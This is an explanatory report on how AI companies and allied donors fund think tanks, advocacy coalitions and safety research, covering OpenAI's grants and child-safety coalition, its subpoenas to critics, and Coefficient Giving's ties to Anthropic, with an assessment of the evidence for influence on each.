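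The Good Lobby (2025), a group that campaigns for transparent lobbying, summarises an investigation by the news outlet Follow the Money into think-tank funding in Brussels. Of about €350 million in funding, at least €115 million came from American sources. The Good Lobby says the American money came "mainly from large technology companies", but this appears to conflict with its own figures. Google, Microsoft and Meta gave just over €7 million in 2023, which is about 6% of the American money and 2% of the whole if the totals are for the same year. Three of the biggest recipients of American money, the World Resources Institute, Brookings and the Atlantic Council, are themselves American.

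These companies spend more on direct lobbying than on think tanks. Kayser-Bril found that seven technology companies, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, declared close to €25 million in EU lobbying costs for 2020. A small sum can still matter to a think tank with few other sources of funding for its work on technology policy.

Recent donor lists and announcements show only part of what AI developers and their largest investors pay. New America's *Our Funders* (2026) and Brookings (2026) list gifts by dollar range. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names the recipients of its policy grants but gives only the grants' combined value.

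| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | New America | $1 million or more | 2026 |
| Amazon | New America | $250,000 to $999,999 | 2026 |
| Apple and Meta | New America | $50,000 to $99,999 each | 2026 |
| Anthropic | New America | $10,000 to $24,999 | 2026 |
| Amazon and Google.org | Brookings | $500,000 to $999,999 each | July to December 2025 |
| OpenAI | 14 projects | $1 million in all, plus up to $1 million in credits | August 2026 |

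Google was still among New America's largest donors nine years after the dispute. The donor lists don't include the purpose of the gifts, so some of this money may be unrelated to AI.

### OpenAI's policy grants

OpenAI offered its grants in April 2026, when it published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals for sharing the gains from AI. It invited work that "builds on these and related policy ideas". More than 400 people and organisations responded, and OpenAI chose 14 projects. The average grant is about $71,000 in cash. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, notes that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum.

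The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, will work with the liberal Urban Institute on AI and employment. The Tax Foundation will study how governments could raise revenue if AI reduces income from work, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that follow workers between jobs. Other grants cover AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control, and sharing information about biological risks.

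These are restricted grants. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* asked applicants for a budget and a list of outputs. OpenAI says it wants recipients to challenge its assumptions, and several of the subjects could produce findings it would dislike, such as a case for higher taxes on AI profits. But it set the themes and picked the winners. None of the 14 summaries proposes to study whether AI companies have too much market power or should pay for the copyrighted work they train on. Two groups are studying a "Right to AI", a policy that could bring OpenAI more customers. This agenda effect would exist even if every report were fair. The projects will report in 2027, so there are no conclusions to assess yet.

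### Counting influence in news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks at industry influence more broadly. Regulatory capture is the process by which public bodies come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. The researchers used earlier studies and news reports to identify 27 mechanisms that make it possible, which they grouped into five categories. They tested the list on 25 articles and then applied it to 75 more from Reuters. According to the paper's summary, the articles were published around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France.

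They found 249 instances in the 100 articles. The two most common categories were influence over public debate and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of laws such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it harms the national interest.

The list is useful for identifying forms of influence, but the count of 249 doesn't measure how much influence companies had. If ten articles quote the same speech by an executive, a coder could record ten instances even if the speech persuaded no official. A private meeting that removed a clause from a law might not appear in any article, because journalists choose what to report and can most easily see tactics used in public.

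Coders must also decide when an argument counts as capture. A company that says a rule will stifle innovation is trying to influence policy, but it may be right, and people with no company ties say the same about some rules. To measure an effect, researchers would need data on outcomes, such as changes between drafts of a law. They could then check whether those changes matched companies' requests more often than other groups' requests, and look for other explanations. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to quantify the extent of capture or its causes, yet they urge the public to treat it as an emergency. Their count can't support that claim, so the evidence for it has to come from the individual episodes they cite.

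### What disclosure rules leave out

Most American think tanks are charities, which file an annual tax return called Form 990. The public version shows broad categories of income but does not have to name donors. Grants from private foundations are easier to trace because foundations must list them in their own returns. A company that gives directly from its own budget does not have to do this, so outsiders often know more about a think tank's funding from foundations than from companies.

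The Quincy Institute scored the 50 think tanks on whether they publish a donor list, update it, name all large donors and disclose donation amounts in useful detail. It rated nine as transparent, including itself, and 23 as partly transparent. The other 18, AEI among them, disclosed almost nothing. OpenAI announced its new grant to AEI, but AEI publishes no donor list that would show other grants.

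People who testify before House committees must fill in a "Truth in Testimony" form, which singles out federal grants and payments from foreign governments. Brookings compiles its donor list to comply with House rules and includes companies, but many witnesses ignore the form. Between 2021 and 2024, 34% of think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from organisations that the Quincy Institute classes as opaque. Before a hearing on drone swarms, however, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute used the form to disclose funding from three defence companies with a stake in the subject.

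The EU has a transparency register for organisations that try to influence its policies. Registered think tanks that do not represent commercial interests must name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the think tank's budget. A think tank with a budget of €5 million would therefore not have to name an AI company that gave it €400,000.

Voluntary donor lists vary widely in detail. New America began to publish the amount and purpose of each donation after the 2017 dispute, according to Cohen, but its 2026 list gives only bands. The top band has no upper limit, so Google may have given $1 million or $10 million. The Niskanen Center's *Niskanen Funders July 2026 Update* (2026) is far more precise, with exact sums, dates and the departments that received the money. It still includes $500,000 from a donor whom the center knows but does not name. Brookings lets some donors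 remain anonymous, but not companies or governments.

Companies can also send money through an intermediary. In a 2024 speech, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, Kanter, the US government's chief antitrust enforcer, complained that companies pay university research centres, whose professors often need not disclose a centre's donors. He described an appeals court that cited a study without knowing that the defendants had paid its author. His department was fighting Google in court at the time, but he gave examples involving several companies. He did not object to paid advocates who argue openly. Companies also fund advocacy groups without saying so, as OpenAI did with a child-safety coalition.

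Better disclosure would not have prevented the dispute at New America, because Google was a well-known donor and Schmidt's name was on a room in the office. But publicity helped outsiders see why the dismissal might matter, and it harmed both New America and Google.

### The case for company money

Think tanks that take company money have several defences, one of which is that funding can give them access to information outsiders don't have. Walmart once offered New America $1 million along with data the think tank could not otherwise have obtained. New America turned down both because it feared compromising its independence. OpenAI's credits similarly let researchers test its models without paying.

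Company grants can also involve less bureaucracy. Sergio Splendore, a sociologist in Milan who won a Facebook grant in 2020, told Kayser-Bril that other funders have "absurd rules", whereas Facebook rewards a project and waits for the result. He did not expect any pressure. However, a newspaper found that Facebook could withhold each year's payment to an AI ethics institute in Munich if it disliked the institute's staff, although the company said its $7.5 million in funding came with no conditions.

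A think tank that refused company money would still depend on donors with strong views. New America once housed Fix the Debt, a campaign for cuts to government spending whose funders were mostly Republicans. Bernard Schwartz, a liberal donor who paid for nearly all of the fellows programme, became so uncomfortable with the campaign that he cut ties with New America. He had no product to protect, but New America still lost his funding. Fix the Debt eventually left as well.

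Having many donors limits the damage any one can do. New America's *Gift Guidelines* commit it to a broad base of support and say it will refuse money from anyone who expects control over research. But having many donors seems not to be enough by itself. Google provided only a modest share of New America's revenue in 2017, yet managers worried because they were hoping for more and other programmes' funding was at stake.

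General support leaves researchers freer than a restricted grant, but if a donor withdraws it, every programme may lose money because of what one of them published. A multi-year commitment that the donor cannot cancel would reduce this risk until it came up for renewal. New America has found general support hard to raise. Cohen reports that it did well at attracting project grants but struggled to cover its fixed costs, and that an internal committee proposed approaching 30 to 40 more potential corporate donors a year.

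## OpenAI's child-safety coalition and the demand to know who funds critics

Unlike researchers, who present their work as impartial, advocacy groups openly argue for one side. People need to know whose side that is, and a group's funding is often the best clue. OpenAI has demanded this information from its critics but been slow to disclose its own funding of such groups. In 2025 it used subpoenas to ask nonprofit critics who paid them. In early 2026 it paid for a child-safety coalition in California, and some of the coalition's members did not know that OpenAI was funding it.

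### Two ballot measures become one

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, had sponsored the bill. Its *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" for the veto. OpenAI's lobbyists were among the bill's opponents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

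Common Sense then planned a ballot measure to let Californians vote on the rules directly, and OpenAI planned a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's proposal largely reflected existing law, while the Common Sense measure would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win, so the milder measure could have cancelled the stricter one even if voters approved both.

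On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media said it had written the text, which required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, stop aiming advertising at children and submit to independent safety audits, with enforcement by the state attorney general. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reported that the measure left out a clause from Common Sense's earlier version that would have let families sue AI companies.

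OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. This was a realistic budget for a whole campaign. Ballotpedia (2025) puts the average cost of a California ballot campaign in 2024 at nearly $8.5 million, or $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, the 546,651 signatures this measure needed would have cost about $8.2 million.

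OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED that the company wanted Common Sense as a partner because voters, lawmakers and parents trust it. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense, said he would use whatever strategy got protections into law. Other child-safety advocates objected. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without its usual allies. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he also warned that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to strengthen the rules later. Common Sense did not answer the specific objections, but said the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country.

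### What the coalition told child-safety groups

Three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, on 8 January, the day before the announcement. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March. On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was its only funder and that several child-safety groups had not known this.

*OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) is the fullest retelling of the Standard's report. Zukas writes for a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around age checks, so the publisher has a commercial interest in the subject. In February, emails to child-safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer. In March, the coalition's public relations firms asked groups to endorse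 a set of principles on AI and children without naming OpenAI at all. The coalition's homepage and member list did not mention OpenAI either.

Two of the 14 organisations listed at the launch resigned when they learned who was funding the coalition, and a third learned of the funding from the Standard's reporter. An unnamed nonprofit leader stopped short of accusing the coalition of "outright lying" but called its emails "pretty misleading". Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, said the website fitted the classic definition of astroturfing, which means presenting a paid campaign as a spontaneous popular one.

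OpenAI paid for the coalition, and the groups gave it their names. The title of Wilkins's article, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, suggests that OpenAI also secretly paid for the groups' work, but the article describes no such payments. No one claims that a group changed its position, either. The Standard described the principles as vague but fairly uncontroversial, and the groups may well have agreed with all of them. The groups complained that they had no chance to decide whether to lend their reputations to OpenAI. Josh Golin, the director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role in time and declined to join.

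Zukas and Gizmodo also point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a role in a company that sells age verification and might profit from a law that requires it. This is a conflict of interest, but there is little sign that it explains the campaign. OpenAI estimates ChatGPT users' ages with its own system, so a law requiring age checks would not oblige it, or anyone else, to buy the other company's product.

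OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's request for comment. It could fairly say that it had announced its support for the measure in January, with wide press coverage, and that anyone who searched for the measure's name would have found OpenAI's name too. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which OpenAI published in June, says that advocacy groups should "be honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing. It does not mention the coalition. It also says that OpenAI has made no donations to "political candidates or campaigns", which is hard to reconcile with paying for a ballot campaign unless OpenAI meant only candidates' campaigns.

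### What campaign-finance law required

California's Political Reform Act requires a group that raises $2,000 or more in a year for a ballot campaign to register as a committee and name everyone who gives it $100 or more. If one organisation supplies at least 80% of the money, the committee must include that organisation's name in its own.

OpenAI disclosed its sponsorship of the coalition in a state form, *Statement of Members* (2026), which Ann O'Leary signed for the company on 22 January. The form gives the committee's name as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, "sponsored by OpenAI", and traces the ownership of the OpenAI subsidiary involved through a parent company whose members include Microsoft. A child-safety group that looked up the committee in February could have learned more about its backers than most think tanks publish about theirs.

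But someone running a small charity has no reason to look up the sender of a friendly email. To discover OpenAI's role, they would have to suspect that a company was involved, know that the coalition was registered as a political committee, and find its registration in a state database. Journalists can also miss the connection. *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, from Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, summarises a local television report that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as if the group had existed without the company.

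The notices required by law are also meant mainly for voters. The February flyer carried its small print because it promoted a ballot measure. By March the coalition was asking for endorsements of general principles that it could take to legislators, which may explain why the notice disappeared. Neither Zukas nor Gizmodo accuses OpenAI of breaking campaign law. The gap seems to be in the law, which lets voters see who is behind an advertisement but does much less to inform an organisation deciding whether to sign something.

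### What became of the measure

Within five weeks of announcing its plan to put the measure on the ballot, OpenAI dropped the plan. In a joint statement on 12 February, Fairplay (2026) and Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed the decision and said they would also oppose any bill that copied the measure. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure formally, so the company had evidently not yet done so.

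The legislature then passed its own bill, SB 1119. OpenAI endorsed it on 31 August and said it built partly on the company's work on the joint measure (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*). Newsom signed it on 10 September. The law requires age checks and independent audits, as the joint measure would have. It also limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the bill, had also written the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. OpenAI therefore supported a law that has much in common with its own proposal and is tougher in some respects, but these events don't show whether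 the coalition affected the outcome.

Common Sense criticised OpenAI despite their alliance. In October its research arm published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which rated OpenAI's new product for teenagers an "unacceptable risk". The testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the product's launch. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. Common Sense campaigns for stricter rules, so it also had an interest in the result, but OpenAI or anyone else can repeat the tests and see if the alerts arrive. An endorsement of a set of principles can't be tested this way, so readers can only ask who organised it.

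OpenAI has been more open about paying for research on the same subject. In November 2026, its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced $2 million for a network of scientists who study AI and children, including money for tools to measure risks and opportunities. The scientists know who is paying them, but the funding could still influence which questions they study.

### The subpoenas to nonprofit critics

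The year before, OpenAI had tried to find out who funded its critics. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, was suing the company over its move away from nonprofit control. Parties to a lawsuit can send outsiders subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. By October 2025, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI suggested that the nonprofits were connected to Musk. It later complained to NBC about the reporter who covered the story.

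O'Leary, who signed the coalition's form three months later, explained in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that OpenAI wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and wanted to know whether the backers held shares in its competitors. The question was reasonable, just as readers of the report on Google-funded academics had reason to ask about Oracle. If Musk or Meta had paid for a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, the public would have had the same interest in knowing.

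The nonprofits said the subpoenas were far too broad and looked like intimidation. Those named by The Decoder denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that the group's members "actually care about this". The San Francisco Foundation, a charity that has also criticised OpenAI, told NBC that its concern was philanthropic, because OpenAI had built its assets for a charitable purpose. Even a group with nothing to hide needs a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and the expense is a much greater burden for a small nonprofit than for OpenAI.

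In a US federal lawsuit, a lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge, who usually considers it only if the recipient objects or refuses to comply. OpenAI's subpoenas are therefore not evidence that a court shared its suspicions. The Decoder describes only one specific link to Musk, and it was a coincidence. The chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, one of the groups OpenAI pursued, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company had named it after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

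There is slightly better evidence that some critics would have accepted a rival's money. According to Ballotpedia, a campaign for a 2026 ballot measure that could have reversed OpenAI's conversion published an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other rich people for funds. But it did so publicly, after OpenAI had sent the subpoenas, and it would have had little need to ask if Musk were already backing it.

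Alexander Oldham's case shows how far suspicion of this kind can reach. Oldham, a Californian with no experience of political campaigns, filed two ballot measures in December 2025 to create state watchdogs for AI companies. He is the stepbrother of a senior employee of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, which is an indirect tie at most and not a funding relationship. He said he had written the proposals himself with help from chatbots and dropped them because of pressure from OpenAI, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). Hackeling's official notice, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26045* (2026), shows that one of the withdrawn measures would have regulated public benefit corporations that develop AI. Anthropic is one of these, so the measure would have been an odd way to help it.

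### The argument for donor privacy

People who give to unpopular causes can suffer if their names become public. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had lost jobs and received threats after being identified. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not have them. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court struck down a Californian rule that charities report their largest donors to the attorney general, even though the state had promised to keep the names confidential. The court has generally upheld laws that require campaigns to disclose who pays for election spending, with exceptions for small parties whose supporters are likely to face reprisals.

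A similar worry could arise in AI policy. An engineer at an AI company might want to give $500 to a group that criticises the company, but would hesitate if the employer could obtain the group's donor list. Privacy also protects billionaires who secretly pay for campaigns against competitors, but they have a much weaker claim to it. The engineer can't control the group with $500, whereas a donor who covers most of its budget probably can.

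### One rule for companies and critics

A single disclosure rule could cover both OpenAI's coalition and OpenAI's critics if it applied only to large gifts. Any organisation that asks others for an endorsement, or lobbies legislators, could be required to name every donor of $50,000 or more in the request itself. Under that rule, the coalition would have had to name OpenAI in its emails in both February and March. Encode and the other nonprofits would have had to disclose any large gift from Musk or Meta, but their small donors would have stayed anonymous. Oldham would have had nothing to report unless someone had given him money.

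A threshold based only on share of budget, such as 10%, would expose someone who gave $5,000 to a group that spends $40,000 a year and, like the EU's rule for think tanks, would miss large gifts to large groups. A fixed sum avoids both problems, but it would still miss a small group that lives entirely on $45,000 from one company. Donors could also split a gift or route it through another organisation, so the rule would have to add up related gifts and name the original source, much as California's form identifies the owners behind a company.

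It would also have to cover individuals with a stake in a company. OpenAI says its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are acting in a personal capacity when they support Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many AI regulations. That may be true, but O'Leary asked whether critics' backers held shares in a competitor, and Brockman's stake in OpenAI as a co-founder is relevant for the same reason.

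Some dissenters would lose money, because a few donors of $60,000 would give less, or nothing, if their names had to appear, and a small group might depend on one of them. An exemption for groups that can show a real risk of reprisals, like the one the courts allow small political parties, would help, although applying for it would also take a lawyer. Even so, disclosure would burden critics less than subpoenas do, because everyone would answer the same limited question in public, whereas a subpoena lets a company choose which of its opponents to question and how much to ask for.

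The same rule would achieve less for researchers. Once Fairplay knew that OpenAI was paying for the coalition, it knew enough to decide whether to join. Someone who learns that OpenAI paid for a study still needs the data and methods to work out whether the money affected the findings.

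## Foundation money with ties to Anthropic in AI policy

OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics' backers owned shares in its competitors. The same question applies to much of the AI safety field, because the field's largest private funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), spends the fortune of an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funds think tanks that advise governments on AI, groups that campaign for safety rules, and technical researchers.

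### Coefficient Giving's share of the field

Coefficient grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a press release about its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. It changed its name partly because it wanted to work with more donors. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, outside donors had by then given more than $300 million on its advice, mostly to global health.

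Fortune (2025) describes Coefficient as one of the largest funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many of its followers came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. They worry most about catastrophes, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety work, including Manifund itself. Some of its figures are guesses based on public information.

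| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |

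Coefficient's share of the total should fall from about 72% in 2025 to about 54% in 2026, even though its own giving will more than double. Both percentages are rough because the bulletin counts some money twice when one funder gives through another, and because Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. The list also omits governments, AI companies' own safety teams and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants strict limits on AI.

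Counting organisations also understates Moskovitz's role. He personally supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He also helps fund Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that is among the seven others.

Coefficient's public grants database is incomplete. It shows $240.6 million in 2026 from the fund that handles most of its AI grants, but leaves out a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, which Coefficient announced in July. It also leaves out a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Manifund runs a second database, Trace, which combines the records of many funders. Software assigned most of its subject labels, and some of its totals are estimates, so it is better for finding a particular grant than for measuring how much went to AI policy.

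### The ties to Anthropic

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He reportedly moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If so, he will not get richer when Anthropic's shares rise, but his charities will have more to give away, so someone who cares about those charities still has a reason to want the shares to rise.

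Estimates of the stake's value circulate online, but the public tax records don't confirm them. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarises the foundation's tax returns only up to June 2024, when it had assets of $7.9 billion. The summary does not list individual shareholdings, and the foundation may not have held the stake at the time.

In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that, as standard practice, it will immediately donate any shares from new investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. The practice applies "going forward", so it does not cover the shares Moskovitz bought in 2021. Coefficient still has a weak interest in the donated shares because it is a large donor to the charity. If the charity received $50 million from AI shares, Coefficient could spend $50 million of its own money on something else.

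The other well-known tie is through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, helped run it for years, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed on its public grant page that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The siblings later left OpenAI to found Anthropic with five colleagues. Karnofsky had already left Open Philanthropy when Anthropic hired him to work on safety, as Fortune reported in February 2025.

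Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list family members, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can require an independent reviewer or tell the staff member to step aside. Staff also may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

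These rules make sense for a grant to a friend's charity but are harder to apply to AI policy. An employee with a spouse at Anthropic could easily step aside from decisions about a grant to Anthropic. But a grant to a think tank that writes about AI regulation also affects Anthropic, as do most of Coefficient's other AI policy grants. The policy's public summary covers the interests of staff but does not mention those of the donors whose money they distribute.

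Foundations outside effective altruism have also invested in Anthropic, including the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Both usually invest through fund managers rather than directly in companies. Rey Ramsey, the president of Nathan Cummings, said Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation suited the foundation's wish to combine financial and social returns. An analyst funded by Ford would therefore have the same indirect tie to Anthropic as one funded by Coefficient, though Ford has much less influence over AI safety research.

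### Horizon fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who know about technology and pays them to work temporarily in government. In October 2023 Politico reported that its fellows, paid with Open Philanthropy money, were working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this network was directing lawmakers' attention to hypothetical disasters and away from present harms such as algorithmic discrimination. They also said the rules it favoured, such as licences for advanced AI, could protect leading companies, including Anthropic, from competition.

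Horizon answered that it had no policy agenda, and Open Philanthropy said it did not choose the fellows or where they worked.

Tax records compiled in GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* confirm that the foundation gave Horizon $11.84 million in general support. The total assets in that listing match the foundation's return for the year to June 2023, so the grant probably dates from that year.

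It is much less clear that the money changed what the offices did. Members of Congress decide whether to take a fellow and whether to follow the fellow's advice. But Horizon's donors can influence the offices without giving instructions, because Horizon decides whom to train, and people who already worry about advanced AI are probably more likely to apply. An office that could not otherwise afford an AI specialist will then hear from one with those worries, and perhaps from nobody who thinks discrimination or market power matters more.

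Researchers could test whether this happened by comparing bills and hearings from offices that had a Horizon fellow with those from similar offices that applied for one but did not get one. They could also check whether an office was interested in catastrophic risk before the fellow arrived. Politico's examples aren't enough to tell, because an office already worried about advanced AI would be more likely to want such a fellow.

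The government can also borrow experts by reimbursing their employers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. According to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner, Georgetown kept paying the salary and benefits of Ben Buchanan, a CSET director, after he joined the Biden administration, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his government work, unlike that of Horizon's fellows, which donors funded. Buchanan's case is better evidence of how a donor can build up a pool of future officials than of a donor paying an official's salary.

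### RAND and the 2023 executive order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a research institute that works mostly for the US government, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Politico also reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, including a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. RAND defended its role, saying that it exists to give this kind of expert advice and that its research was independent of its donors.

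GrantExec lists $10.5 million for RAND, and the rest of the money probably came after the foundation's tax year ended. The tax record lists this money as "general support", but Politico described grants for particular subjects, so the purpose given in a tax record is evidently not enough to establish whether a grant was restricted.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was also directly tied to Anthropic as one of the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors to the company's board. He left the trust in December 2023, which Anthropic said was to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work, but he had been a member while RAND was advising on the order.

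Matheny, who founded CSET in 2019, had worried about catastrophic risks from technology long before these grants. He seems to have attracted support for views he already held, much as drug companies funded the cardiologist Joel Morganroth for methods he already used. The grants gave people with those views more staff and more time when the White House was looking for advice.

The reporting requirement is also weak evidence of an attempt to help Anthropic. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest developers were likely to cross, so Anthropic would have had to comply while a start-up with a small model would not. A donor trying to use regulation to keep out small competitors would have preferred a much lower threshold. But the paperwork would have cost a large company little, so the requirement does not show that the donor was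 willing to hurt Anthropic either.

### The United Nations panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the panel's preliminary report does not establish its independence. It says the panel should explain how it ranked the priorities in a report that shapes a global agenda. It also questions why the panel dwelt on the inadequacy of largely untested governance frameworks instead of building on existing instruments, such as the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

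This is a complaint about an agenda effect. Such panels draw on a field in which one donor pays for much of the work on catastrophic risk, so their members will find more studies of that subject than of others. But a panel could also concentrate on the most advanced models because its members think those models are the most dangerous. A ranking given without reasons fits either explanation. To show that donors influenced the ranking, someone would have to trace the grants of the panel's members and drafters, then compare what those with Coefficient money emphasized with what the others did.

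Anthropic would not obviously profit from the panel's emphasis. Tech Policy Press warns that calling existing rules unfit for advanced models may push governments towards reckless interventions. It gives the example of a June 2026 order from the US Department of Commerce that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model.

### Profit or conviction

The overlap between Anthropic's investors and AI safety's donors has two common explanations. One is that the donors want Anthropic to make money, so they fund people who will help it. The other is that they have believed for years that AI is dangerous, and that they invested and donated for that reason.

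Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million four years before Anthropic existed and began funding CSET two years before, so those early grants must have had a motive other than profiting from an investment in Anthropic. The dates are weaker evidence about later grants, because investing in Anthropic could have given the funder a new reason to continue giving.

Donors seeking profit would also tend to avoid groups that want rules Anthropic dislikes. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is a better test of this than transparency laws, because Anthropic has backed several transparency laws in US states and says that transparency alone is insufficient. SB 1047 would have made large developers take precautions against catastrophes. Its co-sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy grants. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the bill, including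 by limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended it, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The lobbying arm of an Open Philanthropy grantee had therefore supported a stricter bill than Anthropic wanted.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another test of the profit explanation. He led the 2021 Anthropic funding round in which Moskovitz invested, and he has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. According to Manifund, Tallinn's priorities for the fund include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Few policies would hurt Anthropic's business more. Moskovitz became the fund's second donor in 2026.

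Moskovitz's support for Lightcone Commons suggests the same conclusion. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on building superhuman AI, which would end Anthropic's main line of research. But the programme has 15 people evaluating its first round, in which it expects to distribute about $45 million, and it had not published a list of grants by 1 November. The donors may have given more weight to other evaluators' advice.

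Critics of Anthropic are easy to find in the field. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest by more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters on the day of its stock market listing in November. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to the crowd. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This shows that the field tolerates harsh criticism of Anthropic, but it would be better evidence about donors if Nolan had said who funds the critics.

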